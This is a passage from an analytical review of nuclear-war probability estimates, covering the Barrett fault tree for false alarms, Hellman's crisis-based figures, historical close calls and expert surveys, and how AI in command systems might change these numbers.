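Only the first two rows come from systematic records, all of them American. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's system works similarly. They also assume that alarm rates have not changed much since 1983, partly because NORAD stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. The last row is a survey result, but it matters little because terrorist attacks that look like a missile strike are much rarer than ordinary false alarms.

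A simplified calculation with averages illustrates the calm-period part of the tree. The United States held six threat conferences in seven years. If Russia had as many, the two countries together had about 1.7 a year, or 63 in the 37 years that the model covers. If none of them led to an attack conference, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1 in 65 that the next one will. One leader has faced an alarm at that level and did not launch, so the same rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of a launch. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by 1/3 gives about 0.9 per cent a year. Barrett and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of values from ranges instead of using averages, but their figure for calm periods is also roughly 1 per cent.

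This result depends mostly on Laplace's rule. If threat conferences had been half as common all along, there would also have been half as many examples of officers handling them safely. The estimated chance of an attack conference would nearly double, and the result would fall only from 0.87 to 0.85 per cent. Barrett and colleagues report a similar effect in their full model, where lower alarm rates reduce the risk by less than one would expect. This half of the tree therefore comes close to estimating risk from the number of years without a war.

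Crises account for the other half of the risk, although the two countries spend only about 14 hours a year in crisis on the model's average values. The routine alarms become dangerous during a crisis. An average crisis lasts three weeks, long enough for about eight display conferences in each country. The model gives the chance that officers fail to explain an alarm in time as e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time needed.

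With the most likely American values, officers need 3.5 minutes on average to explain an alarm. They have about 20 minutes if the missile seems to come from Russian territory, so only 0.3 per cent of these alarms are still unexplained when time runs out. If the missile seems to come from a submarine near the coast, they have 3.25 minutes, and 40 per cent are still unexplained. Russia's leaders would have almost no time in the submarine case.

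In the base case, the median estimate for the yearly risk of war caused by a false alarm is 0.9 per cent and the mean is 2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the results run from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Barrett and colleagues also ran a version in which leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis, which gave a median of 0.3 per cent and a mean of 1 per cent.

The assumptions that most affect the estimate are the time available to decide, the number of threat conferences, whether an apparent attack comes from land or from a submarine, and the chance that a leader launches, on which nobody has good data. Barrett and colleagues suspect that their figures for terrorism and for crises are too high, but they made that judgement before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They also point out that the tree omits many ways things could go wrong, which would make the total too low.

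They checked their model against the zero-event reasoning. Thirty-seven years without a war caused by a false alarm give an upper limit of 8 per cent a year, and their mean of 2 per cent is below that. They concede that many readers will find 8 per cent too high for the test to be of much use.

The tree is better at comparing policies than at estimating the total risk, because an error in the chance of a launch affects the estimates for both policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If each secretly took its forces off alert half the time, the risk would fall by about half.

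### A false alarm and its place in the model

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles, and further reports kept confirming it. Stanislav Petrov, who was covering a supervisor's shift, had instructions to pass the warning to his superiors immediately because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

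*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London institute Chatham House, explains why Petrov doubted the warning. Soviet doctrine expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and the system could not make out the missiles' trails. Petrov reported a false alarm, and another 15 to 20 minutes passed before it was clear that he was right. He later suggested that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from American territory.

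Barrett and colleagues treat the 1983 false alarm as roughly equivalent to a threat conference that did not become an attack conference. This is a judgement, since the American procedure requires a second type of sensor at that level and the 1983 warning came from satellites alone. In the simplified calculation above, the incident is one of about 63 alarms that ended safely, and one more such alarm would change the chance of an attack conference from 1 in 65 to 1 in 66. Including it therefore makes the estimate very slightly lower, even though many people regard it as the closest the world has come to war by false alarm.

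A more detailed tree could include a separate step for the officer on duty. Somebody would then have to estimate how many of Petrov's colleagues would have passed the warning on, but no record exists to base that estimate on.

The 1995 alarm has far more influence. Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine, and Russia's leaders considered whether to respond. Because this is the only known case of its kind, it lowers the chance of a launch in calm times from one-half to one-third. Barrett and colleagues count it as an alarm that reached the level of an attack conference, but they seem to leave it out when calculating the chance of reaching that level. Including it there would roughly double the estimate for calm periods.

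### Estimating from past crises

Hellman's calculation, published in 2008, starts with political crises instead of sensors. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for a Stanford course, goes through it in plain language. It covers only one route to war, a new crisis over Cuba, and has four steps:

- Three events between 1960 and 2010 could have started such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year.
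- One of the three did, so the chance that an event becomes a crisis is one-third.
- The chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use is 10 to 50 per cent.
- The chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war is also 10 to 50 per cent.

The product is between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. The three events are the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, which led to the Cuban missile crisis; President Reagan's threats in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and the dispute over American missile defences in eastern Europe.

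Including that last dispute is debatable, but it does not affect the result. With six events instead of three, the figure from the first step would double and the figure from the second would halve, so their product would still be one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years, or 2 per cent a year. A single event in 50 years is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 9 a year, and the published range does not reflect that uncertainty.

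All of the spread in the published range comes from the last two steps, for which Hellman had no data. Hellman based the chance of nuclear use on statements by participants in the 1962 crisis, and calls this a crude form of expert elicitation. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 per cent, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

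Hellman set aside the two low estimates because neither man knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or gave enough thought to the possibility of battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. His argument is reasonable, but it raises the bottom of the range tenfold. With Bundy's 1 per cent, the range would start at 0.002 per cent a year. On the other hand, Kennedy may have meant full-scale war, in which case the fourth step discounts the same danger twice. Hellman included that step partly to avoid seeming alarmist.

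Hellman describes the range as a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba. The real risk could still be below the range, since the probabilities estimated by judgement could overstate the risk by more than the missing crises add. Hellman's later chapter puts the risk from all causes at around 1 per cent a year.

Barrett and colleagues compare that figure with their own median of 0.9 per cent for false alarms alone. The two estimates are not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took the chance of a crisis in their fault tree from Hellman. The 1 per cent total also includes deliberate war, so if false alarms alone accounted for 0.9 per cent, only 0.1 per cent would be left for all other causes.

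Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover every route to nuclear war. Their model has 14 scenarios, with separate branches for false alarms, intentional escalation and inadvertent escalation, so it covers the kind of war that the fault tree leaves out. They also list 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war. But they give no probability, saying that any figure would need considerable guesswork because historians disagree about how close each incident came.

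### Whether close calls show danger or working safeguards

Lewis and colleagues examine 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and conclude that the world has been lucky. They too decline to put a single number on the risk, but rate it as high because the consequences would be severe. Their list mixes several dangers, and only four of the incidents were false alarms in warning systems. In another, during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Israel's defence minister reportedly asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration, which would have been a deliberate act, and the prime minister refused. In another chapter of the Johns Hopkins book, Bennett separates 12 cases in which leaders used or may have considered using nuclear weapons from 13 close calls involving accidental or unauthorised detonation.

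The French analyst Bruno Tertrais takes the opposing view, according to Baum and colleagues, that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further and argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war almost zero. Scott Sagan replied that accidents, false alarms and inadvertent escalation can defeat deterrence.

The same false alarm can support both optimistic and pessimistic views of the risk. On 3 June 1980, General William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 2.26 in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched 220 missiles. In a second call, he raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telling the president when Odom called again to say that no other warning system had detected anything. A faulty computer chip had caused the alarm.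 An optimist can point out that the cross-check worked as intended, while a pessimist can reply that it worked with a minute to spare, seven months after somebody had fed a training scenario into the live system.

The optimists have the better argument about calm periods. American warning officers held 999 display conferences from 1977 to 1983, and none is known to have led to an attack conference. But that record is much weaker evidence about a crisis, when commanders have already begun to expect an attack and may accept a single sensor's warning as proof.

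Part of the dispute is whether to count human judgement as a safeguard. In November 1962, Gervase Cowell, a British intelligence officer in Moscow, received the agreed telephone signal that a Soviet attack was imminent. Cowell guessed that the Soviet authorities had caught the agent who was supposed to send it, and did not report the warning to London. Like Petrov, Cowell ignored instructions and was right. Lewis and colleagues regard such decisions as luck that may not last. One could also argue that armed forces choose experienced people for these posts because such people can tell when instructions don't fit the situation. Two good decisions are too few to show which view is better.

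Hellman uses the Concorde airliner to argue for studying close calls. The Concorde had no deaths before its crash in July 2000, but its tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst who looked at these partial failures could have seen the danger before anyone died. Hellman thinks nuclear crises offer the same kind of warning. The comparison works fairly well for computer chips and sensors, which fail often enough for the failures to be counted, but less well for leaders' decisions. Hellman acknowledges that it is often hard to say which of two crises was more dangerous.

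Risk estimates can depend heavily on which historical account is used, as an incident from the Cuban missile crisis shows. American destroyers were forcing a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow its launch. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25 per cent that the crew would have used it, because one of the two officers wanted to. But Baum and colleagues cite another account, in which Arkhipov helped to calm the captain and the submarine was never close to firing. If that account is right, the probability should be close to zero.

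If each of the 60 incidents that Baum and colleagues list had had a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 1 in 560. The rule of three, which divides three by the number of incidents, puts the average chance at no more than 5 per cent. That is three expected wars over the whole period, or 3.8 per cent a year over 80 years, which is the same limit that comes from counting years without a nuclear war. The number of close calls therefore adds no information by itself. The extra information comes from judging how close each incident came to war, which historians dispute.

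### Adding AI to the models

Work from 2025 and 2026 discusses how AI could change the steps in these models but gives no numbers. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) says that AI could reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. Barrett and colleagues' tree could capture only the drop in false alarms, since a missed attack can't cause a war by false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that a rival could mistake an AI accident for aggression, and that failures could spread between AI models that work together.

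The fault tree at least shows where AI would affect the risk. Suppose software cut the average time needed to explain an alarm in a crisis from 3.5 minutes to two. For an apparent submarine attack on the United States, the share of alarms still unexplained at the deadline would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. Over-trust in the software would cancel that gain only if it made leaders at least twice as likely to launch in response to the alarms still unexplained.

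Using one AI system to interpret both satellite and radar data could raise the risk more, because its errors could appear in both. From 1977 to 1983, only about one display conference in 167 led to a threat conference, largely because satellites and radars rarely make the same mistake at the same time. If shared errors led to false confirmation of one alarm in 50, the seven-year total of threat conferences would rise from six to 20.

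An analyst would also have to decide how much of the old safety record applies to a new system. Suppose AI halved the number of threat conferences in the two countries to 0.86 a year. If all 63 safe outcomes still counted, the simplified calculation for calm periods would give a risk of about 0.4 per cent a year. If none counted, Laplace's rule would put the chance of an attack conference at one-half, and the risk would be 14 per cent a year. The second figure is far too high to be credible, because engineers would test the system and officers would still be watching it. But the existing records can't show where the true risk falls between these figures, so the analyst would have to guess or ask specialists.

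## How to compare survey answers with other estimates

The median nuclear expert's 5 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe can't be compared directly with the 0.9 per cent a year from the US–Russian fault tree. The experts' figure is for deaths from wars between any states over 21 years, while the fault tree's is for launches after false alarms in the US or Russia over one year. A fair comparison requires matching the event, then the countries, then the period, and checking the ranges before the medians. On that basis, experts put the risk of nuclear use after a false alarm at about a quarter of the fault tree's estimate, and superforecasters put it at about a fiftieth. An answer such as "AI increases the risk" can't be compared with these estimates without more numbers.

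### Matching the event

Two forecasts of different events can still conflict if one event includes the other. Any nuclear war that kills at least 800 million people also kills at least 10 million, so nobody can consistently think the larger death toll is more likely. If one source gives the broader event a lower probability than another source gives the narrower one, the two disagree, and comparing their forecasts of the same event could only widen the gap.

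The 2005 Lugar Survey is an example of how an estimate depends on which event it covers. Its median estimate for a nuclear attack was 20 per cent over ten years, or about 2.2 per cent a year, which is very high for an expert survey. But according to Barrett and colleagues, 79 per cent of the respondents expected terrorists to carry out the attack. If the risk divides in the same proportion, the risk of an attack by a government is only about 0.5 per cent a year.

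"Inadvertent" needs care because the sources use it differently. Williams and colleagues took their definition, war by false alarm, from the fault-tree paper, but their survey's detailed rules also count a detonation by a state that misread an event as "a provocation", which need not be a nuclear attack. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* defines inadvertent conflict in the same wider way. Jaeck asked about inadvertent escalation, for which the models contain no comparable rate.

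The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that the US Congress ordered, sorts the routes to nuclear war into seven classes, none of them called "inadvertent": preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. False alarms probably belong under "misinformed", and inadvertent escalation under "escalatory", alongside deliberate escalation. The classes can overlap, so adding their probabilities could count some wars twice.

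Estimates may cover events that differ in size as well as cause. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that a detonation after a false alarm would triple the risk of catastrophe, from 5 per cent to roughly 15 per cent. Many experts therefore seem to imagine a detonation that usually leads to far fewer than 10 million deaths. The fault tree ends with a leader attacking the other side's arsenal in the belief that it is a counterattack, and that attack would probably be much larger than the detonation these experts seem to imagine.

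### Matching the countries and the period

Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, estimates the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, with a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent. His estimate is based mainly on relations between Washington and Moscow, so the expert survey's figure for all countries is too broad to compare with it directly. Participants in the 2024 survey attributed 26 per cent of the risk of catastrophe to Russia and NATO. Applying that share to the experts' 5 per cent gives 1.3 per cent by 2045, or about 0.06 per cent a year.

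The formula 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T) converts a probability P over T years into a constant yearly rate. Over the 21 years to 2045, 5 per cent becomes about 0.24 per cent a year, 1 per cent becomes 0.05 and 10 per cent becomes 0.5. Dividing by the number of years gives almost the same answer for probabilities this small, but gives too low a rate for larger ones. In 1997, eleven experts gave a median 29 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 50 years, which is 0.68 per cent a year, although simple division gives 0.58.

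Published conversions to yearly rates are worth recalculating. In their review of earlier work, Williams and colleagues describe a 2015 poll in which 50 national security experts gave a median 5 per cent chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years. That is about 0.2 per cent a year. But their table of yearly rates lists the same poll as 6.8 per cent by 2030, or 0.45 per cent a year, more than twice as high.

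A constant rate is also an assumption, and a doubtful one if AI is changing the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a rough check because it collected forecasts for several dates, although its 12 nuclear experts are too few to settle the matter. Their median forecasts put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity at 1 per cent by 2030, 3.4 per cent by 2050 and 8 per cent by 2100. This implies a risk of about 0.12 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.10 per cent a year after that. Apparently the experts either did not expect new technology to make each decade more dangerous than the last or expected something else to offset it.

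Some forecasts don't give a yearly rate. The Carnegie Endowment workshops assumed a crisis was already under way and set no time limit beyond its length, so converting their answers to a yearly rate requires a separate estimate of how often crises occur. If a crisis occurred every 50 years and had a 1 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear attack, the yearly rate would be 0.02 per cent.

### The main estimates side by side

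In the last column, the brackets after the 2024 survey figures show the middle half of the answers. The brackets after the fault tree's median show the middle 90 per cent of its results, and those after Hellman's figure show Hellman's own range.

| Event | States covered | Period | Method | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million deaths | Any | 2024–45 | Survey of 110 experts (Williams and colleagues) | 0.24% (0.05–0.97%) |
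| More than 10 million deaths | Any | 2024–45 | Survey of 41 superforecasters (same study) | 0.05% (0.007–0.11%) |
| More than 10 million deaths | Any | 2024–45 | Survey of 401 members of the public (same study) | 0.5% (0.05–2%) |
| Detonation after a false alarm | Any | 2024–29 | Survey of experts (same study) | 0.23% (0.02–1.8%) |
| Detonation after a false alarm | Any | 2024–29 | Survey of superforecasters (same study) | 0.02% (0.002–0.09%) |
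| Death of at least a tenth of humanity | Any | 2022–50 | Tournament, 12 experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.12% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity | Any | 2022–50 | Tournament, 88 superforecasters (same study) | 0.06% |
| Nuclear attack, including by terrorists | Any | 2005–15 | Survey of 79 specialists (Lugar Survey) | 2.2% |
| War by false alarm | US and Russia | Systems in use since 1975 | Fault tree (Barrett and colleagues) | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
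| Full-scale nuclear war | Mainly US and Russia | About 60 years of mutual deterrence | Order-of-magnitude argument (Hellman) | 1% (0.3–3%) |
| Accidental or mistaken nuclear use | Any | 1946–2025 | Counting years without one | 0.6–1.2%, at most 3.8% |

Sorting the rows by the last column would not rank the sources by level of alarm. The Lugar Survey would come first partly because it counts a single terrorist bomb in one city as an attack. The same experts gave nearly equal figures for false alarms and for catastrophe, even though they thought most false-alarm detonations would not lead to a catastrophe. The order also would not show which source is right, since none of the forecasts of large wars has had a real test yet.

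The ranges also measure different things. The middle half of a survey's answers shows how much respondents disagree, and each respondent may be more or less certain than that range suggests. The fault tree's 90 per cent range shows how uncertain its builders were about their inputs. Even for the same uncertainty, it would be wider than a middle half because it covers more of the distribution.

### Where surveys and models agree and differ

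The most comparable estimates in the table are the experts' answers on false alarms and those from the fault-tree model. The experts' median is a quarter of the model's, even though their answers cover every nuclear-armed state and the model covers only two. If both covered the same states, the gap would be at least fourfold. However, the middle half of the experts' answers, from 0.02 to 1.8 per cent a year, falls within the model's range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. Comparing only the medians would hide this overlap and make the disagreement look clearer than it is.

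Comparing means gives a similar result. At least a quarter of the experts put the chance of such a detonation before 2030 at 10 per cent or more, so their mean must be at least about 0.5 per cent a year. The model's mean is 2 per cent a year, which is at most about four times as high. It is easy to compare the experts' median with the model's mean by mistake, which would make the model's estimate look nine times as high.

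The experts' median is close to the 0.3 per cent that Barrett and colleagues obtained when they assumed that leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis. Their range under that assumption, 0.001 to 5 per cent, also includes the superforecasters' median. The disagreement may therefore be largely about whether a leader would act on a warning outside a crisis. This is a guess, because the survey had no question on it.

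Superforecasters' estimates are lower than the models' by more than a factor of ten. Their median for false alarms is about a fiftieth of the fault tree's estimate and lies at the bottom of the fault tree's range. Their estimated rate of catastrophe is about a twentieth of Hellman's rate for full-scale war, even though full-scale war is only one kind of catastrophe.

Experts' estimates are also well below Hellman's when they cover the same event and countries. Their figure for Russia and NATO is about a sixteenth of Hellman's, and the tournament experts' figure for the death of a tenth of humanity is about an eighth of his. But a quarter of the experts in the 2024 survey gave answers equivalent to 0.97 per cent a year or more for all countries together, so Hellman would be among the more pessimistic experts but not an outlier.

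Short-term forecasts made during a war can reasonably differ from all of these estimates. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent. That is several times the superforecasters' long-run rate for catastrophe, but a year of fighting on NATO's border may well have been more dangerous than an average year.

### Whether surveys and models are independent

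Agreement between a survey and a model is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates, because modellers borrow experts' judgements. Barrett and colleagues took their rate of nuclear terrorism from the Lugar Survey's answers, although they suspected that the questionnaire's design had pushed those answers up. Leaving the survey out would barely change their result, because in their model terrorism produces about 0.0006 top-level false alarms a year and ordinary causes produce about 0.01.

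Less formal judgements matter more to the risk estimate. The fault tree takes its decision times from values that earlier analysts labelled optimistic, best guess and pessimistic. In the version that assumes calm periods are safe, the estimated risk is roughly proportional to the chance of a crisis, a figure taken from Hellman, so halving that figure would nearly halve the estimate.

Hellman arrives at 1 per cent a year by ruling out 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent. At 10 per cent, the chance of 60 years without a nuclear war would be less than 1 in 500, so that rate is almost certainly too high. Hellman considers 0.1 per cent too low because it would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. The first argument uses the historical record, but the second is a judgement, and the record is slightly better evidence for 0.1 per cent than for 1 per cent.

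Hellman adds that the vast majority of about 1,000 people in informal polls over ten years agreed with both limits. The estimate is therefore partly a survey itself, and naming the two limits may have anchored people's answers. The median expert and the median superforecaster of 2024 both gave rates below Hellman's range. The superforecaster's rate was also below 0.1 per cent, which most people in the informal polls had found too low.

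Other estimates can also influence survey answers. The supporting notes for the 2024 survey quote the fault-tree paper's definitions and list six compilations of nuclear close calls, whose counts range from one incident every two years to one every 24. A conscientious participant could therefore have consulted the model and much of the history behind it before answering. Some people also contributed to several of the projects. James Acton co-wrote the Carnegie study, supplied most of the categories for Favaro's list of technologies, and was one of the specialists whose interviews shaped the 2024 questionnaire.

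This mixing dates back at least to the 1960s, when American analysts judged the danger of an unauthorised launch first by asking experts and later by engineering analysis, according to the National Academies. They add that expert judgement is often the only information available on some nuclear risks. Nearly everyone who estimates the risk also relies on the Cuban missile crisis. If historians concluded that the crisis was much less dangerous than most people think, Hellman's estimate, the crisis half of the fault tree and many experts' forecasts would probably all fall.

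The American records of false alarms from 1977 to 1983 are the closest to independent evidence, but the number of alarms hardly affects the fault tree's result for calm periods. Large disagreements are therefore more informative than close agreement. When estimates from superforecasters and a model rely on much of the same history but differ fiftyfold, most of the difference must come from how they account for events that have never happened.

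### What "the risk rises" adds to a number

Suppose p is the yearly risk of nuclear war without a new technology, s is the share of that risk from inadvertent routes, and m is the factor by which the technology multiplies the inadvertent risk. The inadvertent risk changes from ps to psm, and the rest stays at p(1 − s). The new total risk is therefore p(1 + s(m − 1)).

If p is 0.24 per cent, s is 0.3 and m is 1.5, the risk rises to about 0.28 per cent a year. Over 21 years, that would raise the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to about 5.7 per cent. The values of s and m are illustrative because no survey has measured either. In the next table, p stays at 0.24 per cent while s and m vary.

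| Share from inadvertent routes (s) | m = 1.1 | m = 1.5 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.240% | 0.241% | 0.245% | 0.262% |
| 0.14 | 0.243% | 0.257% | 0.307% | 0.542% |
| 0.3 | 0.247% | 0.276% | 0.384% | 0.888% |
| 0.6 | 0.254% | 0.312% | 0.528% | 1.536% |

A respondent who believed any one of these 16 results would tick "increases the risk", even though the lowest is indistinguishable from no change and the highest is more than six times the starting risk. The two smallest shares match what the 2024 superforecasters' and experts' answers on false alarms imply for the period to 2045. Both leave out inadvertent escalation in the strict sense, and including it would make s larger. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* thought an accident or false alarm was the most likely route to nuclear escalation, which also suggests a larger share.

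Disagreement about p usually matters more than disagreement about m. The experts' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is five times the superforecasters'. If s is 0.3, a technology would have to multiply the risk from inadvertent routes by about 14 to raise the total risk by the same factor.

Readers can easily mistake confidence that a risk will rise for an estimate of how much it will rise. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that AI's effects on conflicts between smaller powers are "somewhat likely" to make war between great powers more probable. It leaves several counterarguments unresolved, including that AI may help crisis management as much as it harms it. "Somewhat likely" describes the chance that m is above 1, so m could still be 1.01 or 10. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, gave figures in early 2025. In remarks quoted in the Carnegie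 Endowment study, he said that nothing was more serious than a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use, even from 5 to 15 per cent. An official can weigh that tripling against the harm of withholding weapons from Ukraine.

Multiplying a value of p from a recent survey to account for AI could also count AI's effect twice. Experts who gave high forecasts in 2024 often mentioned new military technologies, so the 5 per cent probably already includes some of that effect. If 0.24 per cent a year already includes a 15 per cent increase from AI, the risk without AI would be about 0.21 per cent a year.

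In the 2024 survey, the median expert expected limiting AI in NC3 to reduce the risk by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster expected a 7 per cent reduction. These figures allow a rough estimate of m. If the policy removed everything that AI adds, and AI worked only through inadvertent routes making up 30 per cent of the risk, m would be about 1.8 for the experts and 1.25 for the superforecasters. Both assumptions are strong. The policy covers only five states and high-risk uses, so AI's full effect could be larger. Williams and colleagues told participants to ignore what such an agreement would reveal about relations between the states, which removes one likely source of exaggeration.

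The formula also holds the risk of deliberate war constant, though AI might change it. With s at 0.3 and m at 1.5, a fall of about 21 per cent in that risk would cancel the increase from inadvertent escalation. A specialist who thinks AI strengthens deterrence could therefore answer that AI raises the risk of inadvertent escalation without expecting nuclear war to become more likely overall.
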